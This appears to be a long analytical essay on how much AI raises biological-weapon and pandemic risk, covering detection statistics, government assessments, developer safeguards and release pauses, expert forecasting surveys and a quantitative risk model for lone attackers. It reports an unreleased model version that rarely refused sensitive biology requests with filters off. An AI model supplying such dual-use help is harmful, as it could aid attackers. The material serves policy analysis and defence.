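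Changes in detection can reverse the apparent trend in misuse. Suppose there are 50 cases of serious misuse one year and a company finds 10% of them. The next year there are 40, but the company finds half because its monitoring has improved. The reported number rises from five to 20 although misuse has fallen. Reported cases could also fall while misuse rises if people moved to models they can run on their own computers, where no company sees what they ask.

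False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100 million users want to cause an epidemic, and that a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so a company could accurately report 100,000 flagged users when hardly any of them were attackers. Investigating each case, as Anthropic did with these five, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because investigators still have to guess at intent.

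### What official and expert assessments conclude

Public bodies and policy researchers have drawn different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), who are among the most alarmed, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They also argue that safety tests give false reassurance because they rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. RAND published the paper as their own view. The earlier RAND trial found no significant improvement in attack plans when teams used chatbots.

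Brent and McKelvey based their conclusion on conversations with three models, whose answers they judged accurate. They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb. They have a point that written instructions can convey more practical skill than people assume, and Active Site's control group did surprisingly well on a task that people usually learn from a mentor. But an accurate answer to an expert's question doesn't show that a novice would have asked the question or succeeded with the answer. The bomb is also an example from chemistry, and Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State both carried out chemical attacks after failing with biological weapons.

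Denmark's 2026 biological threat assessment reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. According to Sørensen, the Danish centre finds that AI gives limited help to people without a professional background, because chatbots make things up and only someone with training can check the output. The centre expects this to remain true for a while. It judges that AI gives competent people a significant advantage, above all in developing new weapons.

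The Danish view of novices may already be somewhat out of date. Sørensen notes that the two studies the centre cites on chatbots are from 2023 and 2024, and models have since become more reliable. The centre's distinction between novices and competent people holds up better, since it fits both Anthropic's cases, where the users were all professionals, and the *LabBench* result, where the agents had knowledge but needed direction.

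The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which about 100 experts contributed, gives more weight to the pace of change. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of its section on biology, states that AI's relationship with biological research changed fundamentally in the past year.

*AI and biotechnology*, from the German parliament's office of technology assessment (TAB), emphasises uncertainty and recommends continuous monitoring. It also discusses possible precautions, including mandatory synthesis screening and graded access to the most powerful biological models. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) states flatly that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape."

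Some of these differences are smaller than they look, since AI could transform what a well-equipped laboratory can do and still be of limited use to a beginner. But Brent and McKelvey do disagree with the Danish centre about novices, and the laboratory trials produced too few successes to settle the question. None of these assessments gives a figure for how much AI raises the probability of an epidemic.

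### Safeguards and a pause on releases

Developers have tightened their safeguards without waiting for such a figure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability level related to biological weapons, Lawfare reported at the time. The company applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. These were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, since tests had ruled out that the model could meaningfully help sophisticated users.

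Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, once it could no longer rule out such help. It now restricts a wide range of dual-use biological questions, including many that legitimate scientists ask. Sørensen reports that the limits have frustrated researchers and hobbyists, and that one program for planning genetic engineering can no longer use a leading model. If the extra help to attackers is small, the lost research could be the larger harm, though nobody has measured either.

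One way to reduce that burden is to restrict who can use a model, as well as what it will answer. After investigating the five cases, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities was through programmes for trusted users. OpenAI also uses trust-based access for its life-science model, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). This approach seems better suited to the problem than filters alone, because a filter can't determine what a scientist intends. But checking credentials would not necessarily stop a qualified scientist who has bad intentions or works for a state programme.

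Outside testing has led to at least one correction. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in one sensitive test. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, before the public release on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed to this weakness. The correction still matters because the model's own refusals are a backup if the filters fail.

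*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It separately delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

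Neither decision was specifically about biology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more generally that whether people can misuse AI to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards developers choose and how they test them. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of what AI could do for medicine.

Pausing a release can keep a more capable model from the public while its developer improves the safeguards. A pause doesn't affect models that are already available, and people may turn to another company's product. In one of Anthropic's five cases, the operators of a platform for scientists did so when Claude refused to help. They also regained access to Claude within days after Anthropic banned their accounts.

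## Expert forecasts of epidemics with and without AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked specialists and superforecasters for a figure that the official assessments don't give. In the first survey, the median expert thought a human-caused epidemic would become five times as likely if AI reached certain abilities. In the second, most respondents lowered their forecasts or left them unchanged after Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory.

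### The 2025 survey

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025) reports the first survey, of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

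Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that tests in the first quarter of 2026 showed AI had a particular capability. The median expert's first estimate was 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and some of the other scenarios raised it by a similar amount. The superforecasters' results were similar.

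Even at 1.5% a year, human-caused epidemics of this size would be rarer than natural ones. A natural pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has about a 1% to 3% chance of occurring each year, and epidemics that kill 100,000 people must be more frequent. But survey respondents weren't asked how far above 100,000 the deaths might go, so their answers don't show which kind would kill more people in total.

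Respondents gave the 0.3% forecast for 2028 before they assumed any test result, so it includes the AI they thought would exist by then and is also not a forecast for a world without AI. If one person's forecasts are consistent, their overall forecast is the average of their forecasts with and without the test result, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Someone who said 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the result can't have thought the result more than 20% likely, because a fifth of 1.5% is 0.3%. If they thought it 10% likely, their forecast without the result would have to be about 0.17%, and the increase would be ninefold instead of fivefold. Group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly, but it shows why the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% doesn't isolate the risk AI adds.

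### Why the risk did not simply become 1.5%

By the time the survey came out, a model had already matched the top team of virologists. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could do this as of April 2025, while the median respondent had expected it after 2030. Models had probably also reached another of the survey's thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

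The experts estimated the risk of a pandemic in 2028, assuming a test result that most of them didn't expect so soon. They didn't compare one year with another, but TIME wrote that the risk might be five times what it was a year earlier, under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict".

A conditional forecast like this combines the effects of an event with what the event would indicate about other conditions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps them win and then continues, so it would not show whether voting for them harms the economy.

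A test score could likewise be a sign of higher risk without causing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 10% chance of rapid progress in AI's biological abilities, which would make the yearly risk 2%, and a 90% chance of slow progress, which would make it 0.1%. The overall forecast is then 0.29%. The forecaster also thinks a model has a 70% chance of matching the virologists if progress is rapid, but only 3% if it is slow. Learning that a model has matched them raises the probability of rapid progress from 10% to about 72%, and the risk forecast to about 1.5%, roughly five times the original.

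The forecaster's next revision should depend on why the score came earlier than expected. If the test is easy for models, so that they had a 70% chance of matching the virologists even with slow progress, the score isn't evidence of rapid progress and the forecast should return to 0.29%. If progress is rapid, the forecast should rise further, to 2%. The real respondents were wrong about the date, but that alone doesn't show which correction they should make.

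For the models of 2025, the evidence points to a figure below 1.5%. Novices in Active Site's trial could use o3, which had matched the virologists, but AI gave them no measurable advantage on the main outcome. The institute's second survey began after o3 had reached the threshold, yet its median forecast was again 0.3%. This doesn't prove that specialists had considered the higher figure and rejected it, because the survey had a different mix of respondents and some may not have known about o3's score. Much better models have also appeared since.

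### The expected effect of safeguards and screening

Experts in the first survey also gave forecasts assuming that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% when experts also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory synthesis screening. Together, the two measures removed about nine tenths of the increase above 0.3%. They also brought the forecast close to 0.3% in the 10% case.

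The 1.25% is lower than the 1.5% for matching virologists on a test, which is odd because a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus sounds far more dangerous than one in which a model answers questions well. The difference may be noise, since both figures are medians from 46 people. Respondents may also have taken the test score as a sign of other abilities that the question didn't mention. Either explanation is a reason not to rely much on the exact figures.

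The safeguards in this scenario go well beyond what exists now. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the most advanced models would have to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Major economies would also have to make synthesis screening compulsory.

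US screening rules still fall short of this, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt open models in private, outside any regulation. The 0.4% is therefore an estimate of what stricter policies could achieve.

Some of the drop may also come from other biosecurity measures, which the major economies would probably be taking if they had all made screening compulsory. Screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so the risk without the new AI abilities might fall below 0.3%. In that case, AI could account for more than 0.1 points of the remaining 0.4%. A government deciding whether to require screening doesn't need to separate these effects, though, because preventing an attack is worth as much whether or not the attacker would have used AI.

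### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

In the second survey, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all the core tasks in Active Site's trial. The table gives the median predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
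| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the result, largely because they expected novices to do well even without AI. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was at first. The virologists expected a smaller relative gain from AI than the superforecasters did, with medians that imply a gain of a third rather than a doubling. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, though the order of the groups was the same in more than three quarters of their resamplings of the data.

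Respondents also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, a somewhat broader question than in the first survey. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, also disagreed widely, with a median of 0.18% and a middle half from 0.01% to 0.725%.

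Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 best predictors it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A split of 26 to nine is unlikely to be due to chance, so the trial probably made people less worried.

The size of the difference is harder to determine. The main text gives 0.3% as the first-round median for all 77 people, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2% and that 0.3% was the median for the 65 who returned. If the footnote is right, leaving out the 12 people who didn't return changed the median as much as the trial did. The range of answers also narrowed considerably in the second round. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and people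 may move towards a group's view without becoming more accurate.

Respondents lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk modestly, and by less than their estimates of what novices could do. This was reasonable because much of the outbreak risk may come from accidents, states and trained people.

The survey also asked what a later trial with newer models would imply. The median forecast of an outbreak depended on how many novices succeeded with AI:

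| Novices who succeed with AI in the later trial | Median outbreak forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The 25% case assumes that 5% of novices succeed without AI, so it is a fivefold uplift. Risk rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each additional percentage point of success. If that trend held all the way down, the risk would still be about 0.2% when no novice succeeded. Extrapolating from three medians is speculative, but the result fits the view that most of the present risk doesn't depend on novices.

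Few respondents expected a fivefold uplift soon. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11% and the middle half ranged from 8% to 15%. These forecasts may already be too low, because respondents made them before Rodriguez and colleagues traced some of the failures to bad advice that newer models give less often. If surveyed again, respondents could well have regained some of their earlier worry.

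### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Because the answers are so far apart, the estimate depends heavily on whether one reports the median or the mean. The median is the same whether the most worried respondents say 1% or 20%, but expected deaths depend heavily on those answers. The quartiles from the first round of the second survey imply a mean of at least about 0.33%. If one respondent in ten had said 10%, the mean would have been above 1.2%, four times the median. Reporting the mean instead of the median could then raise the estimate almost as much as the AI scenarios did in the 2025 survey. The median is the safer summary of what a typical respondent believes, but it isn't the group's combined estimate of the risk.

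The lowest forecasts are hard to reconcile with history, because the second survey's question counts laboratory accidents as well as attacks. A 10% chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would alone amount to an expected 0.1 such epidemics in the past 50 years, or 0.2% a year, which is forty times the lower quartile of 0.005%. To defend a forecast of 0.005%, a person would need to believe that laboratories have become dramatically safer, or be almost certain that COVID-19 was natural and also believe that the 1977 influenza was natural or killed fewer than 100,000 people.

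Some forecasts may also be too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. Few people have practice telling 0.03% from 0.3%, and someone who thinks of anything below 0.1% as "basically zero" may never give a smaller number. This could exaggerate the risk while hiding part of AI's effect. For example, if a respondent believed that AI would raise the risk from 0.02% to 0.3% but would not answer below 0.1%, a fifteenfold increase would appear as a threefold one.

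By contrast, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Alexander. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. The respondents who expected the virology result after 2030 also underestimated AI progress. These errors don't cancel out the tendency to overestimate rare events, because they concern when AI will gain an ability, not how likely an epidemic is once it has.

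Neither superforecasters nor specialists clearly deserve more trust. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a few years. Specialists know the biology, but some of those in the 2025 survey came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people already worried about the subject. The two groups gave similar answers in that survey, so the choice makes little difference there. Superforecasters did better at predicting Active Site's trial, but that was a single trial, and their accuracy about students in a laboratory may not extend to attackers.

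The secrecy around biological weapons makes such disagreements harder to resolve. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, in which both groups thought a biological catastrophe less likely than one caused by nuclear weapons or AI. The organisers left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared spreading dangerous information, and asked about them in a separate survey. This was sensible, but it probably gave forecasters less chance to test one another's reasoning about these pathogens.

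Events in 2028 won't show much about who was right either, since even 50 years without such an epidemic would only slightly favour 0.3% over 1.5%. Parry and colleagues instead scored respondents on 12 questions about Active Site's trial that had checkable answers. That is probably the best available approach, but respondents who scored well forecast only a slightly lower outbreak risk, so the scores did little to settle the larger disagreement.

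### Later rounds

The Forecasting Research Institute's later expert survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a wider range of AI risks but did not repeat the epidemic question. It reports answers from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the other it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. This is closer to a comparison between less and more AI than the 2025 survey was. Experts also considered smaller AI disasters, those with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. They most often expected these to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

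In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models, and these do cover human-caused epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard for which several leading models research each question online every week and give a probability. Weekly forecasts could show how much a new trial or a more capable model changes the estimate, whereas surveying people again takes months. But the thresholds differ from those in the human surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an example threshold of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, and an epidemic could do $220 billion of damage while being much smaller than one that does $1 trillion.

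In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts he spoke to still thought models were behind the best superforecasters. Researchers at the institute are now using the strategy game Freeciv to study how well models separate cause from signal. They can check a causal forecast by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and seeing what difference it makes.

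## Risk models that turn added ability into expected deaths

A risk model splits the risk of an epidemic into parts, such as how many people could carry out an attack and how many of them would try, and the modeller has to estimate each one. People who disagree about the total can then find out which part they disagree about. That is harder with a forecast of, say, a 0.3% yearly risk, because the forecaster doesn't have to show where the figure came from.

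### From a baseline to a range of outcomes

Murray and colleagues describe a general sequence of six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model, each with a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities without AI, using past frequencies and case studies where they exist. This gives the baseline.
4. Choose evidence about what AI can do, such as scores on a test.
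5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if AI had a given level of ability.
6. Combine the estimates into a total, with a range.

In the fifth step, the experts answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

A computer then combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws one value at random from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and leaving out the lowest and highest 5% gives a 90% interval. Multiplying all the lowest values to get a lower bound, and all the highest to get an upper bound, would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

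Expected deaths are an average, so a median can understate them badly. If a model multiplies two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, the median of the nine equally likely products is 100, but the average is 1,369 because one of the products is 10,000.

Murray and colleagues tested their method on cyberattacks. Their companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), separately estimates how AI changes the chance of success, the number of attacks and the value of the targets attackers can reach. As a check, the team gave one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. Predictions about cybercrime can also be compared with actual losses, so a model that implies ten times the damage would prove flawed if losses stayed flat.

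Models of biological attacks cannot be checked this way. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody has observed a usable frequency for any of the main terms: the number of sophisticated attacks, their success rate or the deaths from each. They call such inputs "structured expert priors", meaning organised guesses by experts. They set up the equations for biological attacks but did not fill in the numbers.

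### An estimate for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, estimates the risk of attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimates draw on case studies, comparisons with other kinds of violence, interviews, and the 2025 survey of experts and superforecasters. The baseline is the world of early 2025, which already had chatbots, so it is not entirely free of AI.

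The AI scenario is hypothetical and assumes that a controlled trial has shown AI raising the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, that AI also helps with planning an attack, and that nobody has added safeguards in response. Active Site's trial found no comparable increase with models from mid-2025, although its participants and tasks were different.

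| | Baseline | AI scenario | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to act | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 11 |
| Share of them who would try in a year | about 1 in 12 million | about 1 in 19 million | 0.64 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 1 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 7 |
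| Deaths if there is one | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 1 |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 7 |

Brackets show 90% intervals. The share who would try is an average calculated from the other rows, because Righetti estimated it separately for groups with different levels of training.

The 2,000 in the last row is lower than 0.15% of 2.5 million, which is 3,750, because 2,000 is the median of the simulated totals and 2.5 million is close to the average of a lopsided range. If those totals follow a log-normal curve, the skewed shape that Righetti used for many of the inputs, the published intervals imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year at the baseline and nearly 60,000 in the AI scenario. These averages are rough and depend heavily on the most pessimistic runs, but they are closer to what "expected deaths" normally means.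 They are about four times the headline numbers.

The baseline and the scenario use the same uncertain inputs, so the large overlap between their intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If there are more would-be attackers than Righetti thinks, for example, both totals are too low. But the model could hardly have shown that AI makes no difference, since the scenario assumes a large gain in ability.

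Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft in March and April 2025 and made their own estimates. Their median yearly probability rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%), and their median for deaths rose from 2,000 a year (100–68,000) to 8,000 (550–250,000). That is about 6,000 added deaths a year, half of Righetti's estimate of 12,000.

This support is weaker than it sounds because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers closer to his. The medians also hide sharp disagreement, since some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap. And with so few people, medians can give odd results. Among the six specialists, the median probability tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, while the median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

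The baseline of 0.15% is also fairly close to the 0.3% in the 2025 survey. Righetti suggests that the survey's figure is higher because it includes laboratory accidents. But the survey counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, ten times Righetti's threshold, which should have made its figure lower. The estimates are also not independent, because the survey supplied some of the model's evidence.

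### Eleven times the people, seven times the risk

In the AI scenario, 892,000 more people become able to act. If they were as likely to try as the original 89,000, they would add about 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, for a total of 1.65%. In Righetti's total of 1.05%, the newcomers add 0.9 points, so each contributes about 60% as much risk as each person who was already capable.

The difference comes from Righetti's judgment about who would try. People with doctorates in laboratory biology are a minority of those capable today, but he estimates that about 0.3 per million of them would try each year, ten times the rate for people with a first degree in science. They therefore account for most of the attacks expected at the baseline. Nearly all the people who newly gain the ability have less training, so the average rate of trying among capable people falls as their number grows.

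It falls even though Righetti also assumes that people without doctorates become twice as likely to try because they know AI help is available. Without that assumption, the risk would have risen by less than a factor of seven.

Little evidence supports either judgment. Four reviewers thought technical training makes people less likely to turn to terrorism, for instance because trained people tend to do well financially, while two argued the opposite. If the four are right, the newcomers could be at least as dangerous per person as the existing group, and the risk might rise elevenfold or more. One reviewer considered raising the willingness figures in the AI scenario but decided that doing so was "too speculative".

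Willingness matters so much because it multiplies ability. When Righetti raised only the science graduates' success rate, to 10%, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raised only their willingness, to one in a million, it stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, it rose above 100,000. A trial like Active Site's can measure only the change in success rate.

### Beside the deaths from natural pandemics

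The figures for natural pandemics below come from a simulation by Madhav and colleagues. The lower figure excludes pandemics that kill more than 50 million people, which account for 68% of the simulated deaths.

| Source of risk | Deaths per year | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers, baseline | 2,000 | Median |
| Lone attackers, added in the AI scenario | 12,000 | Difference between medians |
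| The same, using averages | about 50,000 | Rough calculation |
| Natural respiratory pandemics | 2.5 million | Average |
| The same, without the largest pandemics | about 800,000 | Calculation |

On average, the AI scenario adds about 2% to the deaths expected from natural pandemics, or about 6% if the largest natural pandemics are excluded. Comparing the AI scenario's median with the average for natural pandemics gives a less reliable figure of about 0.5%.

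The natural total may also be too high. Righetti gave the reviewers reference odds of one in a hundred per year for a pandemic with 30 million deaths, which implies 300,000 expected deaths a year from events of that size. The added deaths are 4% of that figure using medians and about 17% using averages. Natural pandemics therefore cause more expected deaths under several ways of counting, although the upper end of Righetti's interval for the AI scenario, 305,000, reaches the lowest of these estimates for natural pandemics.

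Righetti's model gives little weight to the deadliest attacks, so leaving out the largest natural pandemics is less arbitrary than it may seem. The top of his 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 10 million, somewhat below COVID-19's full toll. About one simulated epidemic in twenty is worse, but hardly any kill more than 100 million people. Most of the historical estimates he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 0.4 million to 1.1 million if epidemics with more than 100 million deaths are left out.

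Respondents to the 2025 survey, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much rarer than the natural record would suggest, which is some reason to give the largest epidemics so little weight. But there is little evidence on how deadly an engineered pathogen could be, and the total depends heavily on it. In a second scenario, Righetti assumes that deadlier pathogens also become available, and raises the top of the range to 100 million deaths. The yearly probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the median rises from 14,000 deaths a year to 52,000.

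The restriction to lone attackers matters at least as much, because it excludes states, larger terrorist groups, laboratory accidents and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are the least capable today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. He suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems at this level of ability. The model also leaves out any epidemics that AI might help to prevent, so 12,000 deaths is not an estimate of AI's net effect on pandemics.

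### A small share can still exceed a threshold

Companies and governments rarely set safety limits by comparing a risk with other causes of death. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That is one failure per aircraft in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and the limit would be the same if road deaths doubled. In Righetti's AI scenario, lone attackers cause an epidemic about once every 95 years.

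OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti concludes that the scenario qualifies, since it adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion at the value US agencies put on preventing a death. The match is inexact because OpenAI's definition describes harm that actually happens, whereas 12,000 is an average over many years with no deaths and an occasional year with a great many. Any epidemic in the model would kill enough people to qualify, but the definition includes no minimum probability for such an event.

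California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold, at more than 50 deaths. Anterola and colleagues note that a model built around mass-casualty attacks will miss smaller attacks that the law already covers. Righetti also plots the results by likelihood and impact, as the British government does in its National Risk Register, and finds that the AI scenario moves lone attacks into a more serious category.

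None of this means a government should spend more on lone attackers than on natural pandemics. Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and he recommends specific safeguards that preserve AI's usefulness in medicine. An AI company has a further reason to act on a risk much smaller than the risk from natural pandemics, because it can withhold or restrict its own model but can do little about a virus that crosses from animals to people.

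### The dispute over putting numbers on terrorism

Engineers developed this kind of risk model for machines. Terrorists, unlike a faulty valve, might change their behaviour after somebody publishes a risk assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the usual formula, which multiplies the chance of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences, is therefore unreliable for terrorism.

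In one of their examples, analysts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The attacker chooses the third, so the attacks that the analysts ranked as most likely never happen. Another attacker might trust the analysts and choose the attack the analysts think is most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

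Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In a second example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender protects only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they learn it won't and switch to A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

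This objection has some force for AI, because a chatbot could change what attackers know as well as what they can do. It might encourage more people to try, as Batalis warned, but it could also deter some. In another version of the example, the attacker can check both plans and gives up if neither would work, which cuts the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%. Estimates of willingness based on past terrorists can't capture either effect, and Righetti's doubling is a guess at the encouraging effect.

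Brown and Cox write that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the attackers know things that the analysts don't. They recommend listing the range of probabilities that attackers might act on and choosing the defence that does least badly across that range.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed the US government's 2006 model and found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also found the probability models unnecessarily complicated and far more detailed than the data could support. The council proposed other methods of analysis rather than giving up on modelling.

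Righetti accepts much of this criticism. He keeps the model to six inputs, explains each in words and publishes the reviewers' disagreements. He also warned reviewers that long chains of probabilities tend to produce totals that are too low, because people forget that anyone who gets past one obstacle is probably better than average at the next. He therefore let reviewers override the model's result with their own overall judgment. But he acknowledges that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

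The critics are most persuasive about decisions such as which of two cities to protect, where attackers can respond by switching targets. They are less persuasive about whether a large increase in the number of people capable of an attack would raise the risk, since that doesn't depend on predicting a particular plan. A company that releases a model has in effect judged the risk to be low enough, even if it declines to give a number.

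A range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year is precise enough for some decisions. A cheap safeguard that would be worth having at 1,200 deaths is justified anywhere in that range. But if a restriction would block a lot of medical research and is worth it only above 100,000 deaths, the decision depends on how many people would want to start an epidemic. Righetti's 90% range for that rate spans a factor of a hundred, even among trained biologists.

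## Estimates of extinction and global catastrophe from AI and from pandemics

Almost none of the epidemics in Righetti's model kill more than 100 million people. In estimates of risk, a global catastrophe usually means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, isn't sure that anything in recorded history has killed so large a share within five years. Without a historical frequency to work from, people have to rely on judgment, and their estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, though most people still rank the risk from AI above that from pandemics.

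### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. These widely quoted figures cover a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) quotes Ord's reasoning about pandemics to criticise it. Ord notes that humanity's long survival makes extinction from natural disease unlikely, and that regions where plague killed 25% to 50% of the people eventually recovered. People now live closer together and travel more, but have far better medicine, and he doesn't know which matters more. Most of his 1 in 10,000 estimate therefore comes from the chance that a pandemic brings down civilisation everywhere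 and the survivors never rebuild it.

For engineered pandemics, Ord points to rapid progress in biotechnology, escapes from high-security laboratories and the Soviet weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists at its height. He adds that as more people gain access to a technique, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to do harm. States might also develop extremely dangerous pathogens as a deterrent.

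In an interview after the book came out, Ord described his AI estimate as roughly a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future.

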